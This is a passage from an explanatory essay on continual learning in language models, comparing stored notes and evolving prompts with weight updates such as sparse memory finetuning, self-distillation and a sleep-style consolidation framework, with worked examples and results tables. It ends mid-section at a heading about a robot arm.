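*Memento-Skills* (2026) gives a formula for such a system. With M for the stored notes and q for the new question, the chance of a reply x is

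P(x | W, M, q) = sum over all notes n in M of P(retriever picks n) × P(x | W, n + q)

Suppose the retriever finds the baker's rule nine times out of ten and picks a useless note otherwise. If the model always answers 52 with the rule and never without it, the system answers correctly 90 per cent of the time. Better notes, a better retriever or better weights can each raise this accuracy, and a user who sees only the answers cannot tell which has changed.

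Three early systems introduced much of this design. In Reflexion, a model that failed at a task wrote a short comment on what went wrong and read it before trying again. Voyager played the video game Minecraft and saved programs that worked to reuse in new situations. MemGPT let the model move text between its context window and a larger store, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk.

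### Playbooks, evolved prompts and skill libraries

Newer systems do more to revise their notes. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which Qizheng Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, keeps an itemised playbook. A language model acts in turn as a generator, which attempts a task; a reflector, which works out what helped or hurt; and a curator, which proposes small additions or corrections to the playbook. Ordinary code then merges these changes. Each entry includes a count of how often it has proved helpful or harmful.

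Zhang and colleagues chose small edits because complete rewrites can destroy a playbook. In one of their runs with a simpler method, the model shortened a text of 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single rewrite. Accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the model achieved without a playbook.

GEPA, by Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues, also from 2025, improves a model's prompt, the instructions at the start of its context. It tries a prompt on a few tasks and gives a language model the record of what happened, including any error messages. The model then proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it more widely and adds it to a pool of candidates.

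GEPA keeps in its pool every prompt that is best on at least one task. Suppose one prompt solves the first two of three tasks and another solves only the third. A search that kept only the prompt with the best average score would drop the second prompt and lose whatever made it work on the third task. GEPA can develop both further and combine them. It normally does this before the prompt goes into use, whereas ACE can also update its playbook between real tasks. The title of the GEPA paper claims that this kind of prompt evolution can outperform reinforcement learning.

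*Memento-Skills* stores memory as skills, which are folders that each hold a description, instructions and program code. The system selects a skill for each task, or writes a new one if none fits, and then judges the result. After a failure, a language model reads the record of the attempt and identifies the skill most responsible, and another model call rewrites that skill's files. If a skill keeps failing, the system replaces it or creates an alternative. Before a rewritten skill enters the library, the system generates a test case for it and restores the old version if the new one fails.

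The system was 13.7 percentage points more accurate than a version without evolving skills on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and 20.8 points more accurate on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. The second figure and the relative gain that *Memento-Skills* reports imply that accuracy rose from about 18 to about 39 per cent. The judge compared answers with known solutions, which few real users could supply. Skills carried over best when new tasks came from subjects that the library already covered. The system is not entirely frozen. The language model's weights stay fixed, but the developers trained a separate retrieval model to predict which skill will succeed, because skills with similar descriptions may differ greatly in usefulness.

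### A test on bank customers

Tablan and colleagues tested more directly whether a frozen model can learn from feedback it gets during use. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system used in the experiment. They published their program and data, so others can check the results.

The study used 97 customer-service tasks from the banking part of τ-bench, a collection of tests for AI agents. Another language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the bank's database ends up in the correct state. The agent has to search about 700 documents to find the bank's rules. Even leading models solve only about a quarter of the tasks in a single attempt.

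Each agent attempted all 97 tasks four times, finishing each round before starting the next. The main agent was Mistral Large, whose weights are publicly available, and it ran under three conditions. In the baseline, it could search the bank's documents but kept nothing between attempts. In the second, it wrote its own lesson after each conversation, told only whether it had succeeded. In the third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The lessons took the form "when the customer does this, then do that".

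Tablan and colleagues repeated two of these conditions with Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model. They then let each model read the other's finished notes but not add to them.

| Model | Memory | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Lessons from success or failure | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Lessons from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
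| Mistral Large | Sonnet's notes | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Lessons from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral's notes | 31.4% | 46 |

With corrections, Mistral's success rate was 2.6 times the baseline, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory. With only the verdict, its success rate was 1.6 times the baseline, and it solved five of the 84. Most of the gain therefore depends on someone supplying the right answer after a failure. Many companies have such answers, for example in records of cases that a human later resolved.

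The agents attempted the same tasks four times, so the notes might only have stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues object that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, and that a rule helps only if the agent recognises the situation. They also point to the gains from using another model's notes, but this is weak evidence because stored answers would also help a second model on the same tasks.

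The first round better shows whether lessons carried over between tasks, because by the last tasks in that round an agent's store already contained lessons from most of the others. Mistral solved only nine tasks in the first round with corrections and five with verdicts, compared with six in the baseline. Although the system learned the rules of individual tasks, those lessons did little to help with later ones. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule, and they do not claim to have measured learning on new kinds of task.

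The corrections also helped less often than one might expect. After the first round, Mistral had received the right actions for 88 of the 97 tasks, but it solved only 18 in the second round and 23 in the fourth. Sonnet solved 48 in its fourth. Having the answer in the store was evidently not enough, because the agent still had to search at the right moment, recognise the case and carry out every step. Carrying out the steps may be the main obstacle, since even models that received the relevant bank documents directly in their instructions solved only about 40 per cent of the tasks.

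Mistral did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own, but the table exaggerates the difference because Mistral's own store was empty in the first round, while Sonnet's was complete from the start. A fairer comparison is between the 28.9 per cent Mistral scored with Sonnet's notes and the 24 per cent it scored in its fourth round with its own. Sonnet also did better with Mistral's notes, even though Mistral's success rate was only a quarter of Sonnet's. Patel describes pooling experience across copies of a model as a main attraction of continual learning. Here two different models benefited from each other's experience without any change to their weights.

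Tablan and colleagues ran each condition once, so the numbers would vary somewhat if they repeated the experiment. The baseline also never received the corrections, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the memory from the benefit of the information in it.

### Where the loop breaks

A memory system can record a wrong lesson. If a customer leaves satisfied after getting bad advice, the agent may save that advice as a success. Tablan and colleagues took several precautions against this. The agent could save notes only after a conversation had ended, and if it had failed without receiving a correction, it could record only what to avoid. They also told the agent never to contradict a rule marked as verified. That instruction is sensible when a program checks every result perfectly, as in their experiment. In a real bank, where feedback may be late, missing or mistaken, it would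 also stop the agent from contradicting a wrong rule that had been marked as verified. They leave the handling of such feedback to other parts of Spark, which the paper does not test.

A search may miss the right note because the customer describes the problem in unexpected words, or it may return a note that does not apply. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* gives the example of Claude's memory feature, which may end an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search. Such a remark does little harm, but an irrelevant rule can make the agent do the wrong thing. Mistral solved 13 tasks without memory, but only ten of those same tasks with the notes from corrections. The loss is small enough to be chance, but Tablan and colleagues think that rules may sometimes have been wrongly applied to similar-looking cases. Their harness therefore lets the agent merge two such rules into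 one that states how to tell the cases apart.

Notes also go out of date. If the baker returns to dozens of twelve, the store may contain both her old rule and her new one, and the old one may match the question better. Tablan and colleagues cite AgingBench, a study of how agents deteriorate over long use, which describes two problems: similar entries interfere with one another, and changes to one fact do not reach the notes that depend on it. A system can mark the old rule as replaced, but it would also have to find every price list and standing order it had calculated with thirteen to the dozen.

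## Learning by changing the weights after deployment

Instead of maintaining notes, a provider could train the baker's rule into the model, which changes the weights from W to W′. But an update meant for the baker also changes answers that have nothing to do with her.

### What one update does

An update on new experience works like a step of the original training. The training program sums up the errors in the model's predictions on the new text in one number, the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which shows for every weight how the loss would change if that weight grew slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With s again for the step size, this gives

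W′ = W − s × gradient

The loss covers only the new text, but the same weights also serve the model's other abilities, such as translation and arithmetic.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, the number of rolls in a dozen. Training on its first task, answering customers of ordinary bakeries, has brought w to 12. Its second task is to answer customers of the baker, whose dozen is 13. The loss on the second task is the squared error (13 − w)², whose gradient is −2 × (13 − w). With a step size of 0.25, the first update adds 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5 to w.

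| Updates on the second task | w | Error in the baker's shop | Error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 12.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 12.875 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

After ten more updates the model answers 13 practically everywhere. This is catastrophic forgetting in miniature.

No single number is right for both tasks, so a model with one weight cannot solve both. A second weight makes this possible, but training on the second task alone can still make the model forget the first. Let v count only in the baker's shop, so that the model answers w + v there and w elsewhere. The values w = 12 and v = 1 would solve both tasks. Suppose training starts from w = 12 and v = 0 and uses only examples from the shop. Both weights have the same gradient, so the first update raises each by 0.5. The answer in the shop is now exactly 13, so the loss is zero and training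 stops, but customers elsewhere now get 12.5 instead of 12.

Hou and colleagues sort the classical remedies into four families, each of which would help here. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, which returns w to 12 and raises v to 1. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, so v changes more than w. Isolation freezes w and trains only v, or adds new weights for each task. Gradient-based methods change the direction of an update so that it interferes less with earlier tasks.

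Replay already works for ordinary language models of moderate size. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which models with up to 10 billion weights learned from large new bodies of text. Mixing in a small share of the old text and using a suitable schedule of step sizes kept the loss of earlier performance close to negligible. But the developer has to keep the old data, and the amount to replay grows as the model learns more.

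Without such precautions, language models forget. In one study that Hou and colleagues cite, models with 1 to 7 billion weights lost domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as they continued training on new instructions, and the larger models lost more. Another found that training on a sequence of new tasks also weakened the models' safety training. A third found that part of the measured loss is "spurious forgetting", in which the knowledge is still in the network but the model no longer applies it to the old task. A lower test score therefore does not always mean that an update has erased knowledge. Freezing the lower layers largely prevented spurious forgetting.

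### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose its ability to learn new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Nature, 2024), Dohare and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. The networks gradually got worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network.

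Dead units are one way this can happen. Many networks contain units that output a number z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose that after many updates, one such unit has z = x − 10, while its input x never exceeds 5. The unit then outputs 0 for every input, and a small change in its weights doesn't affect the loss. Its gradient is therefore zero, so ordinary training cannot revive it.

Dohare and colleagues kept their networks able to learn by continually resetting a small fraction of the little-used units to random values. They concluded that gradient descent alone is not enough to keep a network learning indefinitely. Their networks were much smaller than today's language models, so a provider cannot use the result to predict how many updates a large model could take before its learning slowed.

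### Updating a few memory slots

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues applied the idea of isolation to a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They replaced part of one of its 22 layers with a memory layer, a table of a million slots, each with a key and a value. The layer looks up slots as attention does, but the keys and values are trained weights rather than numbers computed from the context. Each token uses only the 32 best-matching slots in each of four parallel lookups.

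Some of those slots do general work, such as helping with grammar, and an update to them would disturb everything. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score = (share of the current lookups that go to the slot) × log(1,001 / (number of background batches that use the slot + 1))

The background is 1,000 batches of ordinary training text. If one slot receives 2 per cent of the lookups for a new fact but also appears in all 1,000 background batches, its score is 0.02 × log(1) = 0. A second slot that receives 0.2 per cent of the lookups but appears in nine background batches scores 0.002 × log(100.1), or about 0.009. Of the two, the update changes only the second.

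The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each from a batch of paraphrases. Each update could change only the 500 highest-scoring slots. Lin and colleagues measured forgetting with Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions that the training did not cover.

| What could change | Fall in the score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| All weights | 89% |
| An adapter | 71% |
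| Selected memory slots | 11% |

Training the adapter on trivia also changes the model's answers to other questions, even though the main weights stay fixed, because the adapter adds its output to the network's for every input. Removing the adapter would restore the old model but also remove the new facts.

Forgetting depended on which slots were updated as well as on the table itself. The model forgot more when Lin and colleagues updated every slot that a batch used, or ranked slots by use alone. Part of the gap in the headline figures comes from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, because the sparse method used a simpler one than the other two methods. When all three used the same optimiser, the sparse method still forgot less, but by a smaller margin.

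A model can store a fact in very few slots. For example, the answer to one of the trivia questions is Vienna, the name of the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp*. The question and all its paraphrases had 169 slots in common, and training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly.

A second test updated the model once for each of 1,824 Wikipedia paragraphs. The model learned the material about equally well with all three methods, and again forgot much less with the sparse one. Both tests concern facts, which an external memory could supply instead. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say their real aim is skills such as programming, where the right piece of experience is harder to look up. They have not yet tested the method on such skills.

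Their model had its memory layer from the start of training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, a 2026 follow-up, adds such layers to models that have already finished training and also reports fast learning with minimal forgetting. A provider would therefore have to alter the network but not train a new one from scratch.

### A model that learns from its own better answers

A frozen model often does a task better with a demonstration in its context. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use this to train the model to do equally well without the demonstration. They look for new weights W′ such that

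P(x | W′, question) ≈ P(x | W, demonstration + question)

Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning or SDFT, uses the same model in two roles:

1. As the student, the model answers a question with no demonstration in view.
2. As the teacher, it reads the question, an expert's demonstration and the student's answer. At every position in that answer, it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
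3. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's as training continues.

Suppose the student begins its reply to the baker's question with "Four dozen rolls make". For the next token, it assigns a probability of 0.98 to "48" and 0.01 to "52". The teacher, which was given her rule, assigns 0.02 to "48" and 0.97 to "52". Shenfeld and colleagues show that the method is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which the reward for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. The reward for "52" is therefore log(0.97 / 0.01), or about 4.6, and the reward for "48" is about −3.9. For "dozen" and "rolls", the teacher's and student's probabilities are roughly equal, so the reward is near zero.

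Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the demonstration word for word, including phrasing it would never have chosen. This moves the model further from its original behaviour than the task requires. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the fine-tuned model was almost twice as far from the original as the teacher was, by a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions (1.26 against 0.68).

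Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model with 7 billion weights three skills in sequence: using software tools, answering chemistry questions and answering medical questions. The model kept each skill while learning the next when trained with SDFT, but with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training moved on to another.

They also trained the model on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after its original training. The model then answered questions without the articles in its context.

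| Training | Fully correct answers | Correct on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Predicting the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed international aid that year, without naming any of the disasters. The 98 per cent result suggests that the model can use the new facts as well as repeat them. The very low result for plain text shows that a provider cannot simply train a model on its recent conversations and expect it to know what they contained.

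SDFT depends on how well a model learns in context, because that determines the quality of the teacher. On the chemistry questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with SDFT than with ordinary fine-tuning. With SDFT, the 7-billion version scored four points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, and the 14-billion version scored seven points higher. If that trend continues, SDFT should suit the largest models best, but Shenfeld and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion weights.

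Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the method. Training takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and the model still forgets some of what it knew. The student sometimes begins its answers with "Based on the text..." even though it has no text, because it learned from a teacher that did. The method also needs expert demonstrations, which few users would provide. They leave learning from ordinary conversations to future work.

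Two later papers examine the balance between learning and forgetting. *iSDFT* (2026) notes that the original method always moves the student all the way to the teacher, which favours new learning most, and adds a way to stop partway. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning differ little when a model learns a single task, so the advantage of self-distillation would lie mainly in preserving what the model already knew.

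SDFT requires no change to the model's architecture. The experiments used ordinary transformers, so the results count against the view that transformers cannot retain what they learn from new experience.

### Training while reading

Test-time training updates some of a model's weights while the model is in use. The model processes a stretch of text, compares its predictions with the actual text, adjusts those weights and continues. The weights then carry information from earlier text, so the model does not have to compare every new token with the whole text.

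Normally the program restores the original weights before the next text. The baker's rule would then last through a very long chat but be lost before the next day's, so this form of the method replaces a long context window but does not provide persistent learning. A provider could keep the changed weights instead, but then updates from successive texts would accumulate, and the problem of forgetting would return.

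NVIDIA describes a recent version, TTT-E2E, on its developer blog. The models have 3 billion weights and were trained on 164 billion tokens. The developers report that they found no limit to how the method scales with longer contexts. The network is a fairly standard transformer whose attention covers only the recent part of the text. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) presents Titans, which departs further from the usual design by adding a separate memory module that changes while the model runs.

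### Parts that update at different speeds

While a transformer is in use, its attention over the context changes with every token, but its weights stay fixed. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) proposes a network, Hope, with a chain of blocks that update at different rates between these two extremes. Each block collects the gradients from a stretch of text and applies them together at the end. In one version with four levels, these stretches range from 16 tokens to 16 million, according to The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting*.

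A fast block would store the baker's rule almost at once, but later chats would soon overwrite it there. If she used the rule every day, the slower blocks would gradually store it too. A remark she made only once would hardly affect them.

Hope did slightly better than a standard transformer and several newer designs on tests of language and reasoning, with models of up to 1.3 billion weights. It also did well at finding a single fact in a long text. These tests show that the design works as a language model, but they provide little evidence about learning over months. Gabe Goodhart of IBM, quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, thinks the results do not resolve the problem of forgetting, though they suggest that spreading updates over several speeds reduces interference.

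### The sleep framework

The same Google group has since added an offline phase, which it presented on 27 October 2026 in a Google Research post, *The sleep framework*. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Language Models Need Sleep*, first made public in an early version in September 2025.

Behrouz and colleagues give two reasons why updating blocks at different speeds is not enough. The slow blocks have a fixed size, so new knowledge eventually competes with old. Also, when a fast and a slow block update at the same time, the model can lose what both held. Their method therefore alternates between a wake phase, in which the model takes in text and its blocks update as in Hope, and a sleep phase, in which it receives little or no new input.

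The first stage of sleep is consolidation. Each block is a mixture of experts, a set of small networks with a router that chooses which of them to use for each token. Suppose a fast block holds the baker's rule and its next update would overwrite it. The training program proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates the fast block's update but does not apply it yet.
2. It sets up a student, a copy of the model with the update applied and with one new, small expert in the next slower block. The model as it was before the update acts as the teacher.
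3. It trains only the new expert, until the student behaves like the teacher again. In this example, the student at first answers 48 and has to recover the 52.
4. It applies the update, activates the new expert and clears the experts that earlier sleep phases had added to the fast block, which can then take in new material.

The new expert has few weights because it consists of two narrow tables of numbers. In a network 4,096 numbers wide, two 4,096-by-64 tables contain about 524,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in one full 4,096-by-4,096 table.

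Two signals train the expert. The first is the difference between the teacher's and the student's token probabilities, much as in SDFT. The second is a reward for imitation. The student sees the beginning of a text that the teacher wrote and has to continue it. The reward is higher if the continuation has the same meaning as the teacher's and differs from it in few characters or tokens. Behrouz and colleagues added this reward because students trained on the first signal alone had the knowledge but used it poorly.

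The second stage, called dreaming, builds on SEAL, a method from MIT. In SEAL, according to MIT News, a model writes its own study material about a new text and then learns from it. In the sleep framework, the routers also pick some experts at random while the model writes, which mixes in unrelated knowledge. The program keeps the pieces with the largest gradients, plus a few random ones for variety. It trains a separate copy of the model on each piece and checks whether the copy does better on a test. The model then learns to write more of the kind of material that helped.

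The paper's abstract describes this as improvement without human supervision, but someone has to supply the test. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, Google's post makes the more limited claim that the method works within a fixed architecture and under training rules that people define. The paper also supports the description of the architecture as fixed, since the "new" experts can be in the network from the beginning, switched off until they are needed in a sleep phase.

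### What the sleep experiments found

The most direct test of forgetting used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from the models' training. The models learned to translate first one and then the other into English. A model that relied only on its context lost most of its gains. Hope with three stages of consolidation did almost as well as when it learned each language separately, and versions with fewer stages did worse. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model forget at least one of the languages. In another test, models with 3 and 8 billion weights learned up to 150 categories of customer request, introduced in groups, and the method again did best.

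A third experiment examines more closely where the gains come from. The models studied encyclopedia passages and then answered questions without access to the text.

| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, transformer with two levels | 48.1% | 44.3% |
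| Sleep, transformer with four levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from dreaming, in which the model writes its own study material. Going from two levels to four, the part that needs Nested Learning, adds only 0.8 and 1.9 points. The model studied all 200 passages in a single training run rather than one after another, so the second column does not measure how well it keeps old passages while learning new ones.

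Some of the other results are weaker than they look. On a set of visual puzzles, the method solved 80 per cent and SEAL 72.5 per cent, but with only eight test puzzles and five attempts at each, the difference is three attempts out of 40. Hope stayed nearly perfect at finding facts in texts of up to ten million tokens, but only after special training for that benchmark, and its score fell substantially without it. The method also raised Qwen3-8B's scores on three mathematics competitions, from 73.8 to 79.2 per cent, from 68.1 to 69.0 and from 42.4 to 46.1. These gains are useful, but the competitions do not test forgetting.

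Shenfeld and colleagues attribute forgetting to training on text that the model would not have written itself, whereas Behrouz and colleagues attribute it to a lack of capacity and therefore add weights. Behrouz and colleagues cite work in which self-distillation made models less likely to express uncertainty as they reasoned, and accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics problems fell by up to 40 per cent. They also cite reports that training collapses when self-distillation is repeated many times.

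Both explanations can be partly right. In the example with w and v, the model needed the second weight, but it still forgot until something protected the first. The sleep framework adds an expert and protects the rest of the student by freezing it while the expert learns. Behrouz and colleagues tested their method without the additional experts, but only on mathematics, where scores fell by about one point. The same comparison on the two languages would be much more informative about forgetting.

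The long-run behavior is also unclear. A fast block can transfer its knowledge to a slower one and clear its added experts, but the slowest block cannot. It will eventually run out of unused experts unless the developer enlarges the network or lets the block overwrite old ones.

### Architecture, size and duration

| Method | Network | Largest model (weights) | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory updates | Transformer with a memory layer | 1.3 billion | 1,824 paragraphs, one update each |
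| SDFT | Ordinary transformer | 14 billion for one skill, 7 billion for several | Three skills |
| Test-time training (TTT-E2E) | Transformer with short-range attention | 3 billion | One text, normally followed by a reset |
| Nested Learning (Hope, 2025) | Blocks with different update speeds | 1.3 billion | One long text |
| Sleep framework | Such blocks with added experts | 8 billion | 150 categories in groups, or two languages in turn |

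An ordinary transformer can learn three skills in sequence and keep them, so its architecture does not prevent learning through weight changes. A different design may still make such learning more efficient or protect old abilities better. The strongest evidence for this comes from Lin and colleagues, whose memory layer greatly reduced forgetting, but they showed this only for facts in a small model.

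The experiments are also short compared with deployment. A provider that trained a model every night would make 365 rounds of updates in a year, each on a large, messy collection of conversations. Lin and colleagues made more updates than that, but each contained a single fact or paragraph. Shenfeld and colleagues taught broader skills, but only three, and with expert demonstrations. Neither experiment was both long and varied enough to test whether a large language model would also show the slow loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues found.

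## Text against weights: a theorem and two direct comparisons

So far, notes and weight updates have appeared in separate experiments, on different models and tasks. A bank with a year of customer conversations would have to choose one method or divide the material between the two. In *Contextual Agentic Memory Is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026), Xu, Dai and Zhang argue that an agent cannot become an expert through notes alone, however many it collects, and that lasting expertise requires changing the weights.

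Part of their argument is that a frozen agent without its notes is no more competent than on its first day, because it answers exactly as it did then. This is true of every frozen model by definition, so no experiment could refute it. How much it matters depends on how often the notes are missing when the agent needs them.

The rest of the argument is a prediction about agents that do have their notes. Xu, Dai and Zhang argue that a memory system finds stored cases similar to the new one, while training can put a general rule into the weights, which the model can then apply to cases unlike any it has seen. They draw on the neuroscience theory of complementary learning systems, in which the hippocampus quickly records single episodes and the neocortex slowly extracts what they have in common. In their view, today's agents have only a counterpart to the hippocampus.

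### The theorem

The prediction takes the form of a theorem about combinations. Suppose an agent has to know how drugs interact. There are k drugs, and some rule determines the result for every pair. The number of pairs is N = k(k − 1)/2. The theorem has four premises:

1. A system with notes and a system that changes its weights learn from the same n pairs, each with its result.
2. The system with notes stores all n pairs and always answers correctly when one of them comes up again.
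3. For any other pair, it retrieves a limited number of stored examples and the frozen model reasons from them. It gets at most a share a of these pairs right.
4. The system that changes its weights searches a set of possible rules that includes the right one, with a learning method that suits this set.

The system with notes answers a share n/N of all pairs from its store and has to work out the rest, so

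accuracy ≤ n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

To reach a target accuracy t, it therefore needs at least

n = N × (t − a) / (1 − a)

stored pairs. With 100 drugs there are 4,950 pairs. If the model gets 60 per cent of unseen pairs right and the target is 90 per cent, the store must hold 4,950 × 0.3 / 0.4, or about 3,713 pairs. With 200 drugs it would need 14,925. Doubling the number of drugs roughly quadruples the number of notes.

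According to standard results in learning theory, the number of examples needed by the system that changes its weights depends on the target accuracy and on how complicated the possible rules are. If the rules are no more complicated for 200 drugs than for 100, the number stays the same.

The gap between the two systems depends heavily on a, the frozen model's accuracy on unseen pairs:

| Accuracy on unseen pairs (a) | Stored pairs needed for 90% overall, with k = 100 |
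|---|---|
| 0% | 4,455 |
| 60% | 3,713 |
| 80% | 2,475 |
| 85% | 1,650 |
| 90% or more | None |

The bound is zero in the last row because a model that already reaches the target on unseen pairs does not need to store the others.

### Can a frozen model find the rule?

The result therefore depends on whether a model that reads examples in its context stays below the target. Xu, Dai and Zhang illustrate the theorem with a rule for combining two numbers: multiply them, add a hidden constant c, and keep the remainder after dividing by a prime. With the prime 101, the numbers 5 and 6 might give 37. Since 5 × 6 is 30, c must be 7, and knowing c is enough to work out the answer for any other pair. For 20 and 30, the product plus c is 607, so the answer is the remainder, 1. A learner that knows the form of the rule needs only one example, while a system with notes would need thousands if its model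 were bad at such arithmetic.

A current reasoning model could do this calculation in its reasoning text, and then one stored pair would be enough for it too. The comparison is also uneven because the learner knows in advance what kind of rule to look for and the frozen model does not, though one more line of text would remove that difference. A neural network is not much like the ideal learner either, since ordinary training on a single pair would almost certainly teach a language model to answer 37 for that pair without teaching it the constant.

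If the results follow no pattern, the stored pairs give no information about the others, so a frozen model can only guess, and training doesn't help. The theorem matters for rules between these extremes, which have a pattern that training can find but that a model reading a limited number of examples cannot. A regularity that shows up only across thousands of cases could be an example.

Even then, a store can hold rules instead of examples. If the agent or a person works out the rule and writes it down, the frozen model can apply it to any pair. Xu, Dai and Zhang accept this, and they cite several prompting methods that help models find new ways to combine what they have read. They also correct their own argument that information theory guarantees a gap. It guarantees one only under additional conditions, and without them someone has to measure *a* in the relevant domain.

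They acknowledge that they ran no experiment comparing the two kinds of system on a leading model with equal computing resources, and they do not claim that anyone can yet update such a model reliably. They say their prediction would be refuted in a given domain if a system with fixed weights consistently matched one with changing weights on new combinations, given the same experience and resources.

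### Eight methods on a small model

In July 2026, Harrington and colleagues at Berkeley came closer to an equal comparison. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* puts eight methods through the same sequences of tests. GEPA and ACE keep what they learn in prompts and playbooks. Ordinary fine-tuning and SDFT, the self-distillation method, use correct answers to change the weights. GRPO and SDPO change them by reinforcement learning, using scores for the model's own attempts. The last two methods compress context. Cartridges trains a block of keys and values, the same size as the block for 2,048 tokens, to replace a much longer text. In-place TTT adjusts some weights as the model reads.

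The sequences represent four kinds of change. In one, the model moves between unrelated subjects, from using software tools to financial calculations to biology, with 500 training examples for each. The prompt methods learned each new subject quickly but got worse at the others, while the distillation methods accumulated them more steadily. Part of the loss may come from the scoring, which gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong format. Each subject requires its own format, so a prompt rewritten for biology can lead the model to format answers about tools incorrectly. A harness could avoid this by keeping a separate prompt for each subject, just as a provider could keep separate adapters.

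To find facts that had changed, Harrington and colleagues compared copies of Wikipedia made between November 2025 and February 2026. They trained the model on these facts and also tested it on facts that had not changed, such as where Jibra'il Dallal died (Aleppo). On a scale from 0 to 1, GEPA scored highest on changed facts, with 0.18 in the first of three periods and 0.24 in the last. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, because its optimisation did not reward keeping them. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15.

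That damage disappeared when Harrington and colleagues cleaned up the test. They removed the many Wikipedia edits that contain no new fact because they only change the format or order of a list, and they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. SDFT then left the unchanged facts intact but didn't learn the changed ones. SDPO and the other reinforcement-learning method did learn some. Both scored about 0.22 in the last period, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. Each round of training was short, with one pass through 500 examples in about 16 updates. SDFT did teach a model about new events in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, so its failure here may be due to the training setup.

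The third sequence uses companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020. The model predicts from each report whether the company's share price will rise or fall over the next 30 days. Each report contains very little evidence of this, so a method has to gather weak signals over the years. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62 per cent, and Cartridges stayed between 55 and 58 per cent. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse at predicting later years. GEPA had filled its prompt with generic advice on financial analysis.

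The 62 per cent is weak evidence. By the end of the sequence only one later year remains, with 50 test reports, so the result amounts to about 31 correct predictions where coin flips would average 25. Coin flips would do at least that well about one time in sixteen, and the study compared eight methods, which raises the chance that at least one would do so by luck.

In the fourth sequence, the agent's own actions change its environment. For example, the agent might create a Gmail label, rename it, and then apply the renamed label to an email.

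| Chains completed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps, Qwen3-32B with an ACE playbook | 32.4% | 46.5% |
| Three steps, Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 0% | 40.0% |
| Five steps, Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 0% | 20.0% |
| Ten steps, Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 0% | 6.7% |

Both the playbook and the weight training helped, but the figures don't show which helps more. The model given the playbook was four times as large as the one that was trained. The smaller model trained on successful runs by stronger models, so it was imitating them more than learning from its own experience. The playbook also had no separate test set, so some of its entries may come from the same chains later used to test it.

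Apart from the playbook in the web tasks, the results come from one model, Qwen3-8B, and the tests on facts and annual reports ran with its reasoning switched off. Harrington and colleagues warn that the methods may compare differently on larger models or with reasoning. This is a serious limit for the prompt methods in particular, because they need a model that can work out why an attempt failed, put the lesson into words and apply it later. SDFT also improves with larger models, so it is hard to predict whether it or the prompt methods would gain more. Still, no single method was best at everything in these tests.

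### A robot arm with and without its notes

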